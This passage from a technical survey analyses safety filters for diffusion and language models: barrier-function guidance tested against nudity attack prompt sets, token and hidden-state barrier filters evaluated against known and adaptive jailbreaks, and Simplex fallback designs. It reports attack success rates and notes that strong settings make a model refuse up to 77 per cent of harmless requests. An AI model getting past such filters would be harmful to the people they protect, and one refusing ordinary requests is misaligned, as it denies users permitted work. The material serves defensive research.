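The link to Shielded Diffusion is looser. For a single negative example, both pushes point the same way, and Kim, Kim and Park choose σ so that their strengths match at one distance d from it. They say this is possible for every d inside the ball, but a condition in their appendix often rules it out. If both strength settings are 1, (r − d)d must be at most 4/e, or about 1.47. With r = 200, the radius in their image tests, the strengths can match only within 0.01 of the ball's centre or surface.

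The program also departs from the formula by resetting σ at every step, so that k is about 0.05 at the typical distance of nearby negatives. As a result, far from all the negatives, the push fades roughly in inverse proportion to the distance, and harmless images get a small push too.

### The critical-window theorem

Kim, Kim and Park use barrier functions to argue that guidance belongs at the start of sampling. Let s run forward from 0 (noise) to 1 (image), let f be the unguided velocity, and let the sampler follow dx/ds = f + λ(s)∇E. For some barrier function h, they assume two conditions at all times and at every state with |h| ≤ δ:

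- The push raises h: ∇h · ∇E ≥ μ, for some positive μ.
- The unguided flow has little effect on h near the boundary: |∇h · f| ≤ L(s)|h|.

Write Λ(u) for the integral of L from time u to a deadline c. The theorem states that h is at least δ at the deadline if

e^Λ(0) h(x₀) + μ ∫ e^Λ(u) λ(u) du ≥ δ

where the integral runs from 0 to c. The factor e^Λ(u) is largest for small u, so a fixed amount of guidance counts for more if it comes earlier.

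The second condition rules out most of the problem the guidance is supposed to solve. On the safe side of the boundary, it implies the ordinary barrier condition with L as the gain, so an unguided sampler that starts safe stays safe if L has a finite integral. By the same argument, one that starts unsafe stays unsafe. Kim, Kim and Park call the assumption strong but defend it by arguing that a draft reaches the unsafe region only near the end, when the flow is weak. But the theorem requires the assumption to hold from the first step.

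The bound is also false as printed. Suppose the state is a single number with h(x) = x, the potential has slope 1 near the boundary, and there is no drift or guidance. Both conditions then hold for any L. If L integrates to ln 2 up to the deadline and the state starts at x₀ = δ/2, the left-hand side is 2 × δ/2 = δ. The theorem then implies a margin of δ, but the state never moves, so the margin stays at δ/2.

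The mistake is a sign error in the appendix proof. The two conditions give dh/ds ≥ −L|h| + μλ, but the proof uses +Lh in place of −L|h|, which is correct only if h is zero or negative. The appendix also claims the converse, that too little guidance cannot produce the margin, but its proof treats μ, a lower bound on the effect of the push, as an upper bound. *Safety-Guided Flow (SGF)*, the conference poster by Kim, Kim and Park, repeats the main bound without a correction and calls earlier guidance "provably better".

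With the correct sign, the best timing depends on whether the draft is safe or unsafe. For an unsafe draft, the factor e^Λ(u) is correct and favours early guidance, because the flow may carry the draft deeper into the unsafe region and an early push reduces the guidance needed later. For a safe draft, the factor becomes e^(−Λ(u)), which favours late guidance, because the flow may reduce any margin gained early. If Λ(0) is ln 2, a push at the start has twice the effect of a push at the deadline for an unsafe draft, but half the effect for a safe one.

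Going from an unsafe start to a margin of δ involves both sides of the boundary, so the theorem supports no general rule. It supports only the claim that early pushes bring an unsafe draft to the boundary with less effort in the worst case, provided the draft stays within δ of the boundary, where the assumptions hold. Nobody can check this for nudity, because h has no formula. Kim, Kim and Park name the first condition, that the push points the right way near the boundary, as a limitation.

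### Tests with nudity prompts

The main experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4 and three sets of prompts designed to make it produce nude images despite safety measures. The sets are Ring-A-Bell (79 prompts), UnlearnDiff (116) and MMA-Diffusion (1,000). The negatives are 515 images generated by the same model that NudeNet, an image classifier, gave a nudity probability above 0.6. An attack succeeds if the new image also scores above 0.6.

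Kim, Kim and Park combined their method with two existing defences that work on text. SAFREE detects unsafe words in a prompt and alters their numerical representation, and Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) steers image generation away from a fixed list of unsafe descriptions. Two other baselines, ESD and RECE, retrain part of the model. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, and its last two columns show image quality on ordinary prompts. A higher CLIP score means that an image matches its prompt better.

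| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.797 | 0.809 | 0.962 | 25.04 | 31.38 |
| ESD | 0.456 | 0.422 | 0.628 | 27.38 | 30.59 |
| RECE | 0.177 | 0.284 | 0.651 | 33.94 | 30.29 |
| SLD | 0.481 | 0.629 | 0.881 | 36.47 | 29.28 |
| SLD + Safe Denoiser | 0.354 | 0.526 | 0.481 | 36.59 | 29.10 |
| SLD + Safety-Guided Flow | 0.228 | 0.353 | 0.297 | 36.83 | 28.13 |
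| SAFREE | 0.278 | 0.353 | 0.601 | 25.29 | 30.98 |
| SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | 0.127 | 0.207 | 0.469 | 22.55 | 30.66 |
| SAFREE + Safety-Guided Flow | 0.051 | 0.164 | 0.423 | 23.73 | 30.36 |

Adding Safety-Guided Flow to SAFREE clearly helps. Assuming one image per prompt, it cut the number of successful Ring-A-Bell attacks from 22 to 4. Its advantage over Safe Denoiser is less certain. With Safe Denoiser, 10 attacks succeeded on Ring-A-Bell and 24 on UnlearnDiff, compared with 4 and 19 with Safety-Guided Flow. Differences that small could be due to chance, and the table has no error bars. Image quality hardly suffers, but 42 per cent of the MMA-Diffusion prompts still succeed. These prompts often contain no explicit words, so a text defence has trouble catching them.

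NudeNet both selected the negatives and scored the results, so a kind of nudity that it fails to recognise is missing from the negatives and also counts as safe in the output. The table reports how often NudeNet flagged images, and nobody checked this against human judgment.

Kim and colleagues also ran a test without this circularity. They drew 3,000 negatives at random from a collection of inappropriate images, including violence, hate and sexual content, and scored the results with a different classifier, Q16. Safe Denoiser lowered the average probability of inappropriate content from 0.223 to 0.187 without a text defence, but only from 0.153 to 0.144 when added to SAFREE. The combination did worse than SAFREE alone in two categories, illegal activity and shocking content. The gains were smaller than in the nudity tests, but the prompts and categories also differed, so the comparison does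 not show how much the earlier results depended on NudeNet.

### When to intervene

The best evidence for early guidance is an experiment that does not depend on the theorem. With time running from 1 (noise) to 0 (image), Kim, Kim and Park varied the window in which Safety-Guided Flow acts in combination with SAFREE. In one series, the windows all began at 1 and differed only in length. In another, longer windows had weaker guidance to keep the total the same. A third moved a window of fixed length to later times. In all three series and on all three prompt sets, attacks succeeded least often with the earliest windows, from 1 to 0.8 or from 1 to 0.6. Safe Denoiser showed the same pattern with one exception.

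In the first series, lengthening the window only added guidance, yet more attacks succeeded, so the late guidance was harmful. The theorem cannot explain this, even with its sign corrected, because extra guidance never lowers its bound. Kim, Kim and Park think that prolonged guidance destabilises the sampler and can leave samples stuck in the unsafe region. The harm may be smaller at ordinary strengths, since the first and third series used guidance 20 times as strong as in the main results.

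Other results suggest that guidance matters most in the middle of sampling. Jaiswal and Farooque prove that π becomes nearly constant as the image approaches pure noise, so an early draft contains little information about whether it will end safe. In a test with handwritten digits, the average gradient of log π fell from 2.32 at step 100 to 0.225 at step 900, where step 1,000 is pure noise. Koulischer and colleagues also expect a low weight at the start, because the probability of the unwanted class then equals its overall frequency, which is usually low. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that guidance in general helps most at intermediate noise levels.

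The mixture formula for D partly reconciles these findings. The exact change in the predicted image, D_safe − D, equals w(D_safe − D_unsafe). For an ordinary prompt, w is close to zero at the start, so the exact method changes the prediction little at that stage. An early correction makes sense for an MMA-Diffusion prompt, where w is about 0.96 from the first step because 96 per cent of the unshielded images are unsafe. The nudity tests therefore favour early guidance partly because of the prompts they use.

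*Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) steers a flow-matching model with a nudity detector. Its push contains the gradient of log π multiplied by t/(1 − t). By the same formula, this product equals (D_safe − D)/t for an exact detector, so it stays finite at the start and is largest late in the run for drafts that are about to end unsafe. The paper gives the factor t/(1 − t) as a reason why guidance is strongest early, but the gradient it multiplies shrinks at high noise.

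Late guidance also helps somewhat against copying. Kim, Kim and Park trained a model until it reproduced its training images, then used those images as negatives. The 95th-percentile similarity between generated and training images fell from 0.437 to 0.338 with a guidance window from 1 to 0.8, and to 0.317 with a window from 1 to 0.05. The longer window produced lower-quality images, with an FID of 43 instead of 32. Copying may depend more on fine detail than nudity does, and the window tests of Gadginmath and colleagues showed that later steps determine fine detail.

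Stopping the shield early also leaves the last step unguarded, which is the only step where Shielded Diffusion can guarantee anything about the output itself. The finished image then needs a separate check.

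## Barrier filters on language models

Researchers have also tried barrier filters on language models, at three places in text generation. The first filter removes candidate tokens before the model draws the next one. The second changes the hidden state, a long list of numbers that the network computes for each token on the way to a prediction. The third steers an idealised version of the transformer (the network behind most language models) whose layers form a continuous process. This third filter so far exists only in theory and in a tiny simulation.

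| | Next token | Hidden state | Idealised transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The text so far | Hidden state at one layer | Vectors for all tokens |
| Time | Tokens | Tokens | Depth in the network |
| Dynamics | Append a token (exact) | The state moves as the filter directs (assumed) | Equations that simplify a real network |
| Control | Which tokens stay in the draw | A change to the state | Movement of the first token |
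| Derivatives of h | None | First | First and second |
| Enough control? | No, suitable tokens can run out | At that layer, but not over the later text | Only in some regions, and with unlimited force |
| Safe start? | Usually | Not always | Both h and its rate of change must qualify |

The state is fully observed in all three cases. In all three, h also comes from a trained classifier, so the specification gap remains.

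### Removing tokens from the draw

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, introduced the token filter. If x is the text so far and x + t is the same text with token t added, the filter keeps t only if

h(x + t) ≥ γ h(x)

where γ is between 0 and 1. This is the discrete barrier condition with γ = 1 − αΔt. The filter masks all other tokens. With γ = 0 it is an ordinary blocklist, which removes only tokens that make the text unsafe. With γ = 1 the score may never fall.

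Suppose h is 0.5 and γ is 0.4, so the next text must score at least 0.2. Four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 would give scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.4. The filter removes the last two, although the third would leave the text safe. The remaining probabilities are then rescaled to 0.71 and 0.29.

Unlike Gaussian noise, a token draw has finitely many possible outcomes, so the filter can test each one before the draw. If h starts at or above zero and a permitted token always exists, then after k tokens h is certain to be at least γᵏ times its starting value, despite the random sampling. The filter doesn't need a gradient to guarantee this.

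Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) prove in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* that the filter changes the distribution for each draw as little as possible, measured by KL divergence. As with any masking, minimizing the change at each token does not minimize the change to the distribution over whole texts.

The experiment tested the filter on Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and used a sentiment classifier for h. A text counted as safe if its "positive" score exceeded both its "neutral" and "negative" scores. The 50 openings, each five tokens long, were chosen because they scored as positive but the unfiltered model continued them in a non-positive way. The filter controlled up to 30 further tokens. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, rated the results from 0 to 1.

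| γ | Tokens rejected per text | Naturalness | Positiveness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
| 0 (blocklist) | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
| 0.2 | 299 | 0.333 | 0.356 | 0.135 |
| 0.4 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| 0.6 | 335 | 0.347 | 0.350 | 0.135 |
| 0.8 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
| 1 | 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |

The ratings show no clear trend from γ = 0 to γ = 0.8, so the barrier condition adds little to a blocklist in this test. The barrier condition did better in the 2024 experiment, rejecting 138 to 162 tokens per text against the blocklist's 210, but that experiment used only one opening sentence. At γ = 1 the texts became more positive but also stranger, and one continued "I agree with you on" with a string of hashtags that ended in "#eaa".

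The sentiment classifier is also weak in this role because its developers trained it on complete texts, while the filter applies it to fragments. It may misjudge "It is a", and it blocks "You are clumsy" even if the sentence would have continued "but you have high aspirations!" Miyaoka and Inoue therefore also tried a version that samples blocks of three tokens and tests only the end of each block. It collects K blocks that pass and picks one. All of its texts ended up positive. A rival method that picks the best of K blocks without a strict test failed in 30 per cent of cases with K = 2, and in none with K = 5.

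This version no longer makes the smallest change because it favours likely blocks twice. The model samples them more often, and the program then picks among the samples in proportion to their probability. If two permitted blocks have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the program picks the first about 94 per cent of the time when K is large, compared with 80 per cent under rejection sampling.

### Prefixes with no safe continuation

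The sure guarantee fails if no permitted token exists. The published program checks tokens in order of probability until 30 pass, and it has no exit if fewer than 30 do.

A text can score as safe even when it has no natural safe continuation. For example, "My colleague's home address is" reveals nothing private, but every natural ending does. Such a prefix is like the speeding car that can no longer stop before the wall. Because a language model gives every token some probability, a nonsensical continuation will often pass the filter's test. In practice, the program may therefore produce gibberish rather than get stuck.

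A value function solves this problem by scoring a prefix according to what can follow it. For a finished text, let V(x) = h(x). For an unfinished one, let

V(x) = min( h(x), max V(x + t) )

where the maximum is over all next tokens t. V(x) is then the lowest score along the best possible continuation. If V(x) is non-negative, at least one next token has a V at least as high, so a filter that uses V in place of h never runs out of tokens.

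Suppose token A gives a score of 0.6, but its best continuation scores −0.2. Token B gives 0.3 and can continue to a finished text that scores 0.4. If the current score is 0.5, a filter based on h with γ = 0.4 permits both tokens, and the model may well choose A. A filter based on V permits only B, since V is −0.2 for A and 0.3 for B.

Another value function is π(x), the probability that the unshielded model will finish x safely. Multiplying the probability of each token t by π(x + t) and rescaling gives the model's exact distribution conditional on finishing safely, as Doob's transform does for diffusion. In the earlier example with the banned word, π is 0.1 for opening A and 1 for opening B, so equal odds become 1 to 10 and A gets its correct share of 9 per cent.

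Both functions are hard to compute. With 100,000 possible tokens, a prefix has 10¹⁵⁰ continuations of 30 tokens, so practical methods estimate the value from samples.

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses such an estimate. It treats generation as a constrained decision process, in which a policy chooses tokens to do a task well while keeping the total safety cost within a budget. A learned model assigns each token a non-negative cost, and the state consists of the text so far and the remaining budget z. If later costs are not discounted, a budget of 10 and costs of 3, 4, 0 and 5 give z = 7, 3, 3 and −2. Because costs are non-negative, z stays negative once it falls below zero.

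They then make the task cost infinite whenever z is zero or below. They prove that an optimal policy with a finite average cost stays within the budget almost surely, because an average that includes an infinite cost with any positive probability is itself infinite. The theorem therefore assumes that a safe policy exists for the prompt, and it applies only to the exact optimum.

The InferenceGuard program replaces the infinite penalty for breaking the budget with a large finite penalty, n. Suppose some safe policy has an average task cost of C, and costs are non-negative and undiscounted. The best policy under the finite penalty then has an average cost, including any penalty, of at most C, so its chance of breaking the budget is at most C/n. With C = 5 and n = 1,000, this upper bound is 0.5 per cent.

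The program samples several continuations, keeps the most promising and repeats, but this search does not find the best policy either. A small network called a critic uses the hidden state to predict whether the budget will last to the end. The critic learns from the base model's own responses, so it estimates π rather than V. If the estimated probability is 0.5 or lower, the program applies the penalty to the continuation, even if a safe ending exists. At the end, the program checks the actual budget.

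In tests, 91.04 per cent of answers from Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, stayed within the budget, as did 100 per cent of those from Beaver-7B-v3, which has it. The first figure is far from almost-sure safety, and both depend on the learned cost model. Ji and colleagues also tried adding the budget to methods that choose one token at a time. This did not help, because z does not affect those methods until it changes sign, and by then the violation is irreversible.

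*RBCBF*, a 2026 ICML paper, instead backtracks from bad prefixes. It treats a violation at the end of the text as risk that built up along the way, and uses that risk to choose which earlier step to return to. Like rejection, backtracking is too late once an agent has acted on the text.

### Steering the hidden state

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) places the filter inside the network. Its method, BarrierSteer, checks the hidden state at layer 20 for each token and corrects it before the later layers use it. Unlike a token, a hidden state can change by a small amount, so gradients are available again.

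The barriers' training data came from responses to 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection. The requests used nine kinds of jailbreak, which are ways of getting a model to comply despite its safety training. A classifier labelled each response as safe or unsafe, and every hidden state in the response inherited that label, giving about 2.75 million examples per model. The labels are crude, since the harmless opening of a harmful answer counts as unsafe. But they also train the barriers to predict whether a response will turn out unsafe, which makes the barriers partly value functions.

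The default version uses four barriers h₁ to h₄. The training penalises a safe state if any barrier is negative, and an unsafe state if none is clearly negative. The filter then merges them into one smooth function:

B = −(1/κ) ln( e^(−κh₁) + … + e^(−κh₄) )

B is never higher than the lowest of the four, so if B is non-negative, all of them are. B is at most (ln 4)/κ below the lowest, or 0.014 when κ = 100. A single merged constraint also has a closed-form solution. A correction takes 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 191 for SaP, an earlier method that uses linear boundaries and searches for each correction by gradient descent.

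For the dynamics, Tran and colleagues assume that the filter can set the hidden state's velocity directly. If aₜ is the hidden state for the current token, the proposed velocity is v = aₜ − aₜ₋₁. When a barrier is negative, the filter finds the velocity u closest to v for which

∇B(aₜ) · u ≥ −α B(aₜ)

and replaces aₜ with aₜ₋₁ + u. Suppose B is linear and falls from 1 to −1 between two tokens. With α = 0.01, the condition requires B to rise by 0.01 from its previous value, so the filter cancels the whole fall and B ends at 1.01. Even a small α can therefore cause a large correction.

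Under the theorem, a safe state stays safe and a violation shrinks to at most e^(−α) times its previous size at each step. At α = 0.01, halving a violation could take 69 tokens. The program does not guarantee even this, because the proof treats u as a movement from the current state, while the program adds it to the previous one. If a linear B rises from −3 to −2, the condition already holds and the filter does nothing. The violation stays at 2, although the theorem's upper bound is 1.98.

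The experiments used 80 harmful requests that were not in the training data. Adaptive attacks search for a prompt that works against the defended model. The table shows percentages before and after adding BarrierSteer. The last two columns show scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Known attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
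|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 71.9 → 71.9 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.7 → 63.1 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 46.5 → 46.6 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 55.7 → 55.7 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

Known attacks almost stopped working, but more than half of the adaptive attacks on Gemma still succeeded. Qwen2-1.5B's mathematics score fell by half, as it did with SaP. As in the nudity tests with NudeNet, the same classifier labelled the training examples and judged the results.

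The results also depend on the choice of α. Tran and colleagues say they used α = 0.01 for these figures, but for every model except Qwen2-1.5B the figures match the appendix results for 0.1. At 0.01, adaptive attacks succeeded 73 per cent of the time on Gemma, slightly more often than without a defence, and 61 per cent of the time on Ministral. Higher values make the model less useful. On Qwen2-1.5B, α = 1 reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks to 3 per cent, but the model then refused 77 per cent of harmless requests, and its MMLU score fell to 37.8.

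Another experiment used a separately trained barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm, such as fraud and violence. Without a filter, 22.8 per cent of Qwen2-1.5B's responses were harmful. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7 per cent on average, and the merged barrier reduced it to 0.9 per cent. Enforcing only the two most violated barriers left 10.6 per cent, worse than the single-barrier average.

The merged barrier B in this experiment used κ = 0.01, which puts it at least (ln 14)/0.01, or about 264, below the average of the 14 barriers. If that average is below 264, B is negative even when every barrier is satisfied. Once any barrier is negative, the filter therefore requires a very large correction, especially with α = 1, as in this test. With κ = 50, which keeps B close to the lowest barrier, 7.6 per cent of responses were harmful. Tran and colleagues say a small κ works better because it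 takes more of the barriers into account, but the larger corrections may also explain the difference. They report only harmful rates for this test, so the effect on usefulness is unknown.

Their guarantee holds only if the learned barriers capture the intended safety property, and they claim no worst-case guarantee for the text. A hidden state may look safe at layer 20 and still lead to harmful text after the later layers and token sampling. They also say that a single correction may not bring the state into the safe set.

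### Controlling the first token

Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, model the network itself with equations. Each token is a vector that moves on an ellipsoid as it passes through the layers, with depth treated as time. The controller adds one artificial token in front of the prompt and steers only that token. A classifier gives the last token's vector a toxicity score q, because that vector determines the next word. For a threshold θ, the barrier function is h = θ − q.

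The control does not appear in the first derivative of h because, at any moment, the last token's velocity depends on where the first token is, not on how fast the first token is moving. A braking car has the same structure. The brake sets the rate u at which the car's speed x₁ changes, and x₁ is the rate at which its position x₂ changes. If h = x₂, the first derivative of h is x₁, and u appears only in the second.

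The filter therefore works with a second function,

h₁ = dh/dt + αh

whose derivative does contain u. If the filter keeps h₁ non-negative, then dh/dt ≥ −αh, which is the ordinary barrier condition. Both h and h₁ must be non-negative at the start. For example, if h is 0.2 but falling at a rate of 0.5, and α is 1, then h₁ is −0.3. The guarantee does not cover this start, even though the score is still safe.

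The control must also be able to influence h₁. Silvestre and colleagues prove that at any given state, the first token can push the last token's velocity in every direction for almost every choice of the network's weights. The exceptional weights can differ from state to state, however, so a given network may still lose control at some states. As an analogy, suppose control fails when a weight w equals a state y. For any given y, control works for almost every w, but a network with a fixed w loses control whenever its state passes through y = w. The survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) therefore needs qualifying where it summarises the result as saying that a toxicity classifier defines a barrier function for almost every choice of weights.

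Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* and require checking the actual weights throughout the region where the filter operates. The gradient of the score must also be non-zero there. Any smooth score on an ellipsoid has a highest and a lowest point, where its gradient is zero, so the region cannot be the whole ellipsoid. The required control grows without limit near such points. The guarantee no longer holds if the state leaves the region.

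They also add a margin, because the ordinary condition allows h to approach zero. They use a barrier Lyapunov function, which becomes infinite at the margin m:

V(h) = ln( h / (h − m) )

Whenever h is below a target level set above m, the filter makes V fall toward its value at that target. Since V stays finite, h never reaches m. It also never falls below its starting value or the target, whichever is lower. With a margin of 0.1, a target of 0.3 and a decay rate of 2, h must rise at a rate of at least 0.115 when it is at 0.2, whereas the ordinary condition with gain 1 would let it fall at a rate of 0.2. If h starts below the target, it must already be rising fast enough at the start.

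Singh and colleagues tested these settings on a transformer with only two tokens, each a point on a circle, from 150 random starts. The median closest approach to the boundary was h = 0.34, compared with 0.08 for the earlier filter. Neither filter let h fall below zero, but two of the 150 runs (1.3 per cent) broke the margin. The theorem covers continuous time, and Singh and colleagues suspect that the simulation's finite steps caused these failures.

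The margin also raised the typical control effort (its root mean square) from 0.43 to 24.2, which on a unit circle is a speed of nearly four turns per unit of time. When the simulation added worst-case disturbances of size 0.10 to the control, h fell below zero in 18 per cent of runs with the new filter and 55 per cent with the earlier one. At size 0.20, the figures were 65 and 78 per cent.

### Using a smooth copy of the classifier

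The filter needs second derivatives of the score, but many classifiers have kinks where these do not exist, and others are available only through queries. Singh and colleagues suggest running the filter on a smooth copy instead. Let q be the classifier's score and q̃ the copy's, and suppose they never differ by more than η. If the filter keeps the copy's score at least m below the threshold, then

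θ − q = (θ − q̃) + (q̃ − q) ≥ m − η

so the classifier keeps a margin of at least m − η. With m = 0.10 and η = 0.03, this is 0.07. If the threshold is 0.5, the copy's score stays at or below 0.40, and the classifier's at or below 0.43. The rule is useful only if m is larger than η. With η = 0.12, the classifier's score could reach 0.52.

Certifying η is difficult because it is the largest difference over all states the system might reach, not an average over test examples. If 10,000 random states show no difference above 0.03, we can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 0.03 per cent of states from the same distribution have a larger difference. The filter can also change that distribution, since it steers toward states that the copy rates as safe, including those it rates too favourably. Testing every point on a grid is impossible because a grid with ten values for each of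 1,000 coordinates would have 10¹⁰⁰⁰ points.

If the classifier's score changes by at most L per unit of distance, averaging it over a small ball of radius r gives a copy with η at most Lr, which is 0.03 for L = 30 and r = 0.001. But L is hard to bound tightly for a large network and unknown for a classifier that can only be queried. The average is also an integral over every coordinate, which a program can only approximate.

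Singh and colleagues state that their guarantees concern the idealised model and the score, not the behaviour of a deployed language model. Their model leaves out a real transformer's separate layers, finite precision and random token draw. Each new token also begins another pass through the network, which needs to start from a state that meets both conditions. The theorem does not show that when one pass ends safely, the next starts from such a state.

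## Simplex designs: switching to a fallback that is known to be safe

A Simplex design lets an unverified controller run a machine until its next action would put the machine in a state where a simple, verified controller could no longer keep it safe. A switch then gives control to the verified controller. This requires no gradient, whereas most barrier filters need a function h with a useful gradient to correct a risky step.

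### An architecture for risky upgrades

The design came from the problem of changing software in a running factory. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a line manager who refused a tested improvement because the last change to the control code had stopped the whole process. Engineers usually protect against computer faults by running copies of a program on several machines and following the majority, but this does not help with upgrades. If they upgrade a minority of the copies, the old majority outvotes the new ones, and if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new version brings the system down.

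Sha and colleagues instead allow two controllers to behave differently as long as both meet the same safety requirements. Similarly, an airliner's oxygen masks are a poor substitute for a pressurised cabin, but they keep the passengers alive. In a demonstration, a computer balanced an upright pendulum. Audience members could insert any bug they liked into the new controller, and the balancing got no worse than before. *The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a plasma process that deposits thin films.

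*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes the same principle in the Boeing 777. The aircraft's normal flight controller is new and complex. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which pilots had relied on for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise.

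### The recoverability invariant

Let f(x, u) be the state that follows x under action u, and let b(x) be the fallback's action at x. A state is recoverable if the fallback, starting there, would keep the machine safe forever. The switch accepts a proposed action u if f(x, u) is recoverable and otherwise applies b(x).

Suppose the current state x is recoverable. The switch accepts u only if the next state is recoverable. If it rejects u, the next state is f(x, b(x)), which lies on the fallback's safe path from x. The rest of that path is also safe, so this next state is recoverable. By induction, a machine that starts in a recoverable state never leaves the recoverable set. Every recoverable state is safe because it is the first point of a safe path.

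The proof makes no assumption about the source of u, which can be a neural network, a person or a random number generator. Phan and colleagues (2019) call an action unrecoverable if it would lead within one time step to a state from which the fallback is not guaranteed to keep the system safe.

Suppose a car is 50 metres from a wall and moving at 20 metres per second, and the fallback is to brake at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 40 metres, so the state is recoverable. The controller chooses an action every half second. If it proposes to hold the speed, the car will be 40 metres from the wall and still need 40 metres to stop, so the switch accepts. If it proposes to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the car will be 39.75 metres away at 21 metres per second and need 44.1 metres, so the switch rejects the action and the fallback brakes. A rule that checked only whether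 the car had hit anything would have accepted the acceleration, and the car would have hit the wall at 6.6 metres per second even if it had braked fully from then on.

The rule can be overcautious. It may switch to the fallback when the car could still have swerved to safety, because this fallback can only brake. A more capable fallback can recover from more states, so the main controller has more freedom.

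The fallback must also take over in time. In the 1995 design, three computers monitor one another, and a faulty leader loses control at most two sampling periods after its violation becomes detectable. With a period of 0.1 seconds, the car travels another four metres in that time, so the safety margin must include that distance. Sha adds that faults in the complex controller must not be able to corrupt the switch or the fallback.

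*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of CPS* (2021) removes the need to verify the fallback in advance. The switch checks the fallback's planned commands while the system runs and keeps the last plan that passed. In a simulation of several F-16s, neural networks caused a collision when they ran without the switch, but with it the aircraft circled one another as if at a roundabout.

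### Safe Model Predictive Diffusion

*Safe Model Predictive Diffusion with Shielding* (Kim, Majd and colleagues, 2025) puts the recoverability test inside Safe MPD, a diffusion planner that parks vehicles. Safe MPD needs no neural network because it uses the vehicle's equations of motion and a cost function J, which penalises distance from the parking space and errors in heading. At each of 100 denoising steps, it draws 20,000 noisy variants of the current plan, weights each by e^(−J/λ), where λ is a tuning constant, and then moves the plan toward the weighted average.

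A random variant almost never obeys the equations of motion. The planner therefore keeps only the variant's commands and simulates the path that they would produce. A procedure called shielded rollout makes this path safe. It uses a backup policy and a set C of states in which that policy can hold the vehicle safely for ever, such as standing still in free space. For each command uₜ in turn, the program does the following:

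1. It computes the next state, f(xₜ, uₜ).
2. It simulates the backup policy from there for a fixed number of steps, T_B.
3. If every simulated state is safe and the last one is in C, it accepts uₜ and moves on to the next command.
4. Otherwise, it goes back to xₜ and follows the backup policy for the rest of the plan.

Without the set C, the test would have to simulate an endless future, which no program can do. Shielded rollout makes all 20,000 variants safe, so their weights depend only on cost. Their average may still be unsafe, because averaging a path to the left of an obstacle with one to the right can give a path straight through it. The program therefore applies shielded rollout again to the finished plan.

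The theorem states that a vehicle that starts in C and follows the finished plan, then the backup policy, stays safe forever. The published induction assumes only that xₜ is safe, which is too weak because a car about to hit a wall is still safe at that moment. The hypothesis should be that, from xₜ, the backup policy reaches C within T_B steps without leaving the safe set. This is true at the start because the vehicle is already in C. If the program accepts a command, the test has just shown that the hypothesis holds for the next state. If it rejects one, the vehicle follows a backup path that the hypothesis already covers. The published proof uses this stronger fact when a command is rejected but leaves it out of the hypothesis, so the theorem still holds after the correction.

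The guarantee also depends on several assumptions about the vehicle and its surroundings:

- The equations of motion must be exact, and the program must know where all the obstacles are.
- The path between two safe states must also be safe. The program checks a state every 0.25 seconds, so a vehicle moving at 2 metres per second covers half a metre between checks.
- The backup policy must really hold the vehicle safely once it reaches C. Kim and colleagues also define this policy as able to reach C from every safe state, which is impossible for a fast vehicle just in front of a wall. The proof does not need this, because the program tests each case.

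The experiments simulated a car and two versions of a tractor with a trailer in a car park with 36 obstacles. The trailer also must not jackknife (fold too far against the tractor). The table compares Safe MPD with a planner that adds a penalty for unsafe states and one that uses gradient steps to push paths away from those states. Each entry gives the percentage of 100 trials in which the vehicle reached the space safely, then the percentage with a violation.

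| Vehicle | Penalty | Gradient guidance | Safe MPD | Safe MPD, seconds per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 100 / 0 | 89 / 4 | 100 / 0 | 0.32 |
| Tractor-trailer, speed set directly | 64 / 36 | 51 / 43 | 100 / 0 | 0.58 |
| Tractor-trailer, limited acceleration | 81 / 19 | 80 / 20 | 98 / 0 | 1.63 |

Only the third vehicle really tests the Simplex idea, because it needs time to brake. Commands to the first two set their speed directly, so the backup policy can stop them at once, and every collision-free state is recoverable. For the third vehicle, planning took almost three times as long as with the penalty method, because each check has to simulate the whole stop. In two trials it failed to reach the space, but it did not collide or jackknife.

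A fourth method replaced each unsafe command with the nearest safe one. It took 33 minutes per plan for the car with only six obstacles, and exceeded the one-hour limit for both trailers. Safe MPD doesn't need to search for the nearest safe command because its fallback is ready in advance.

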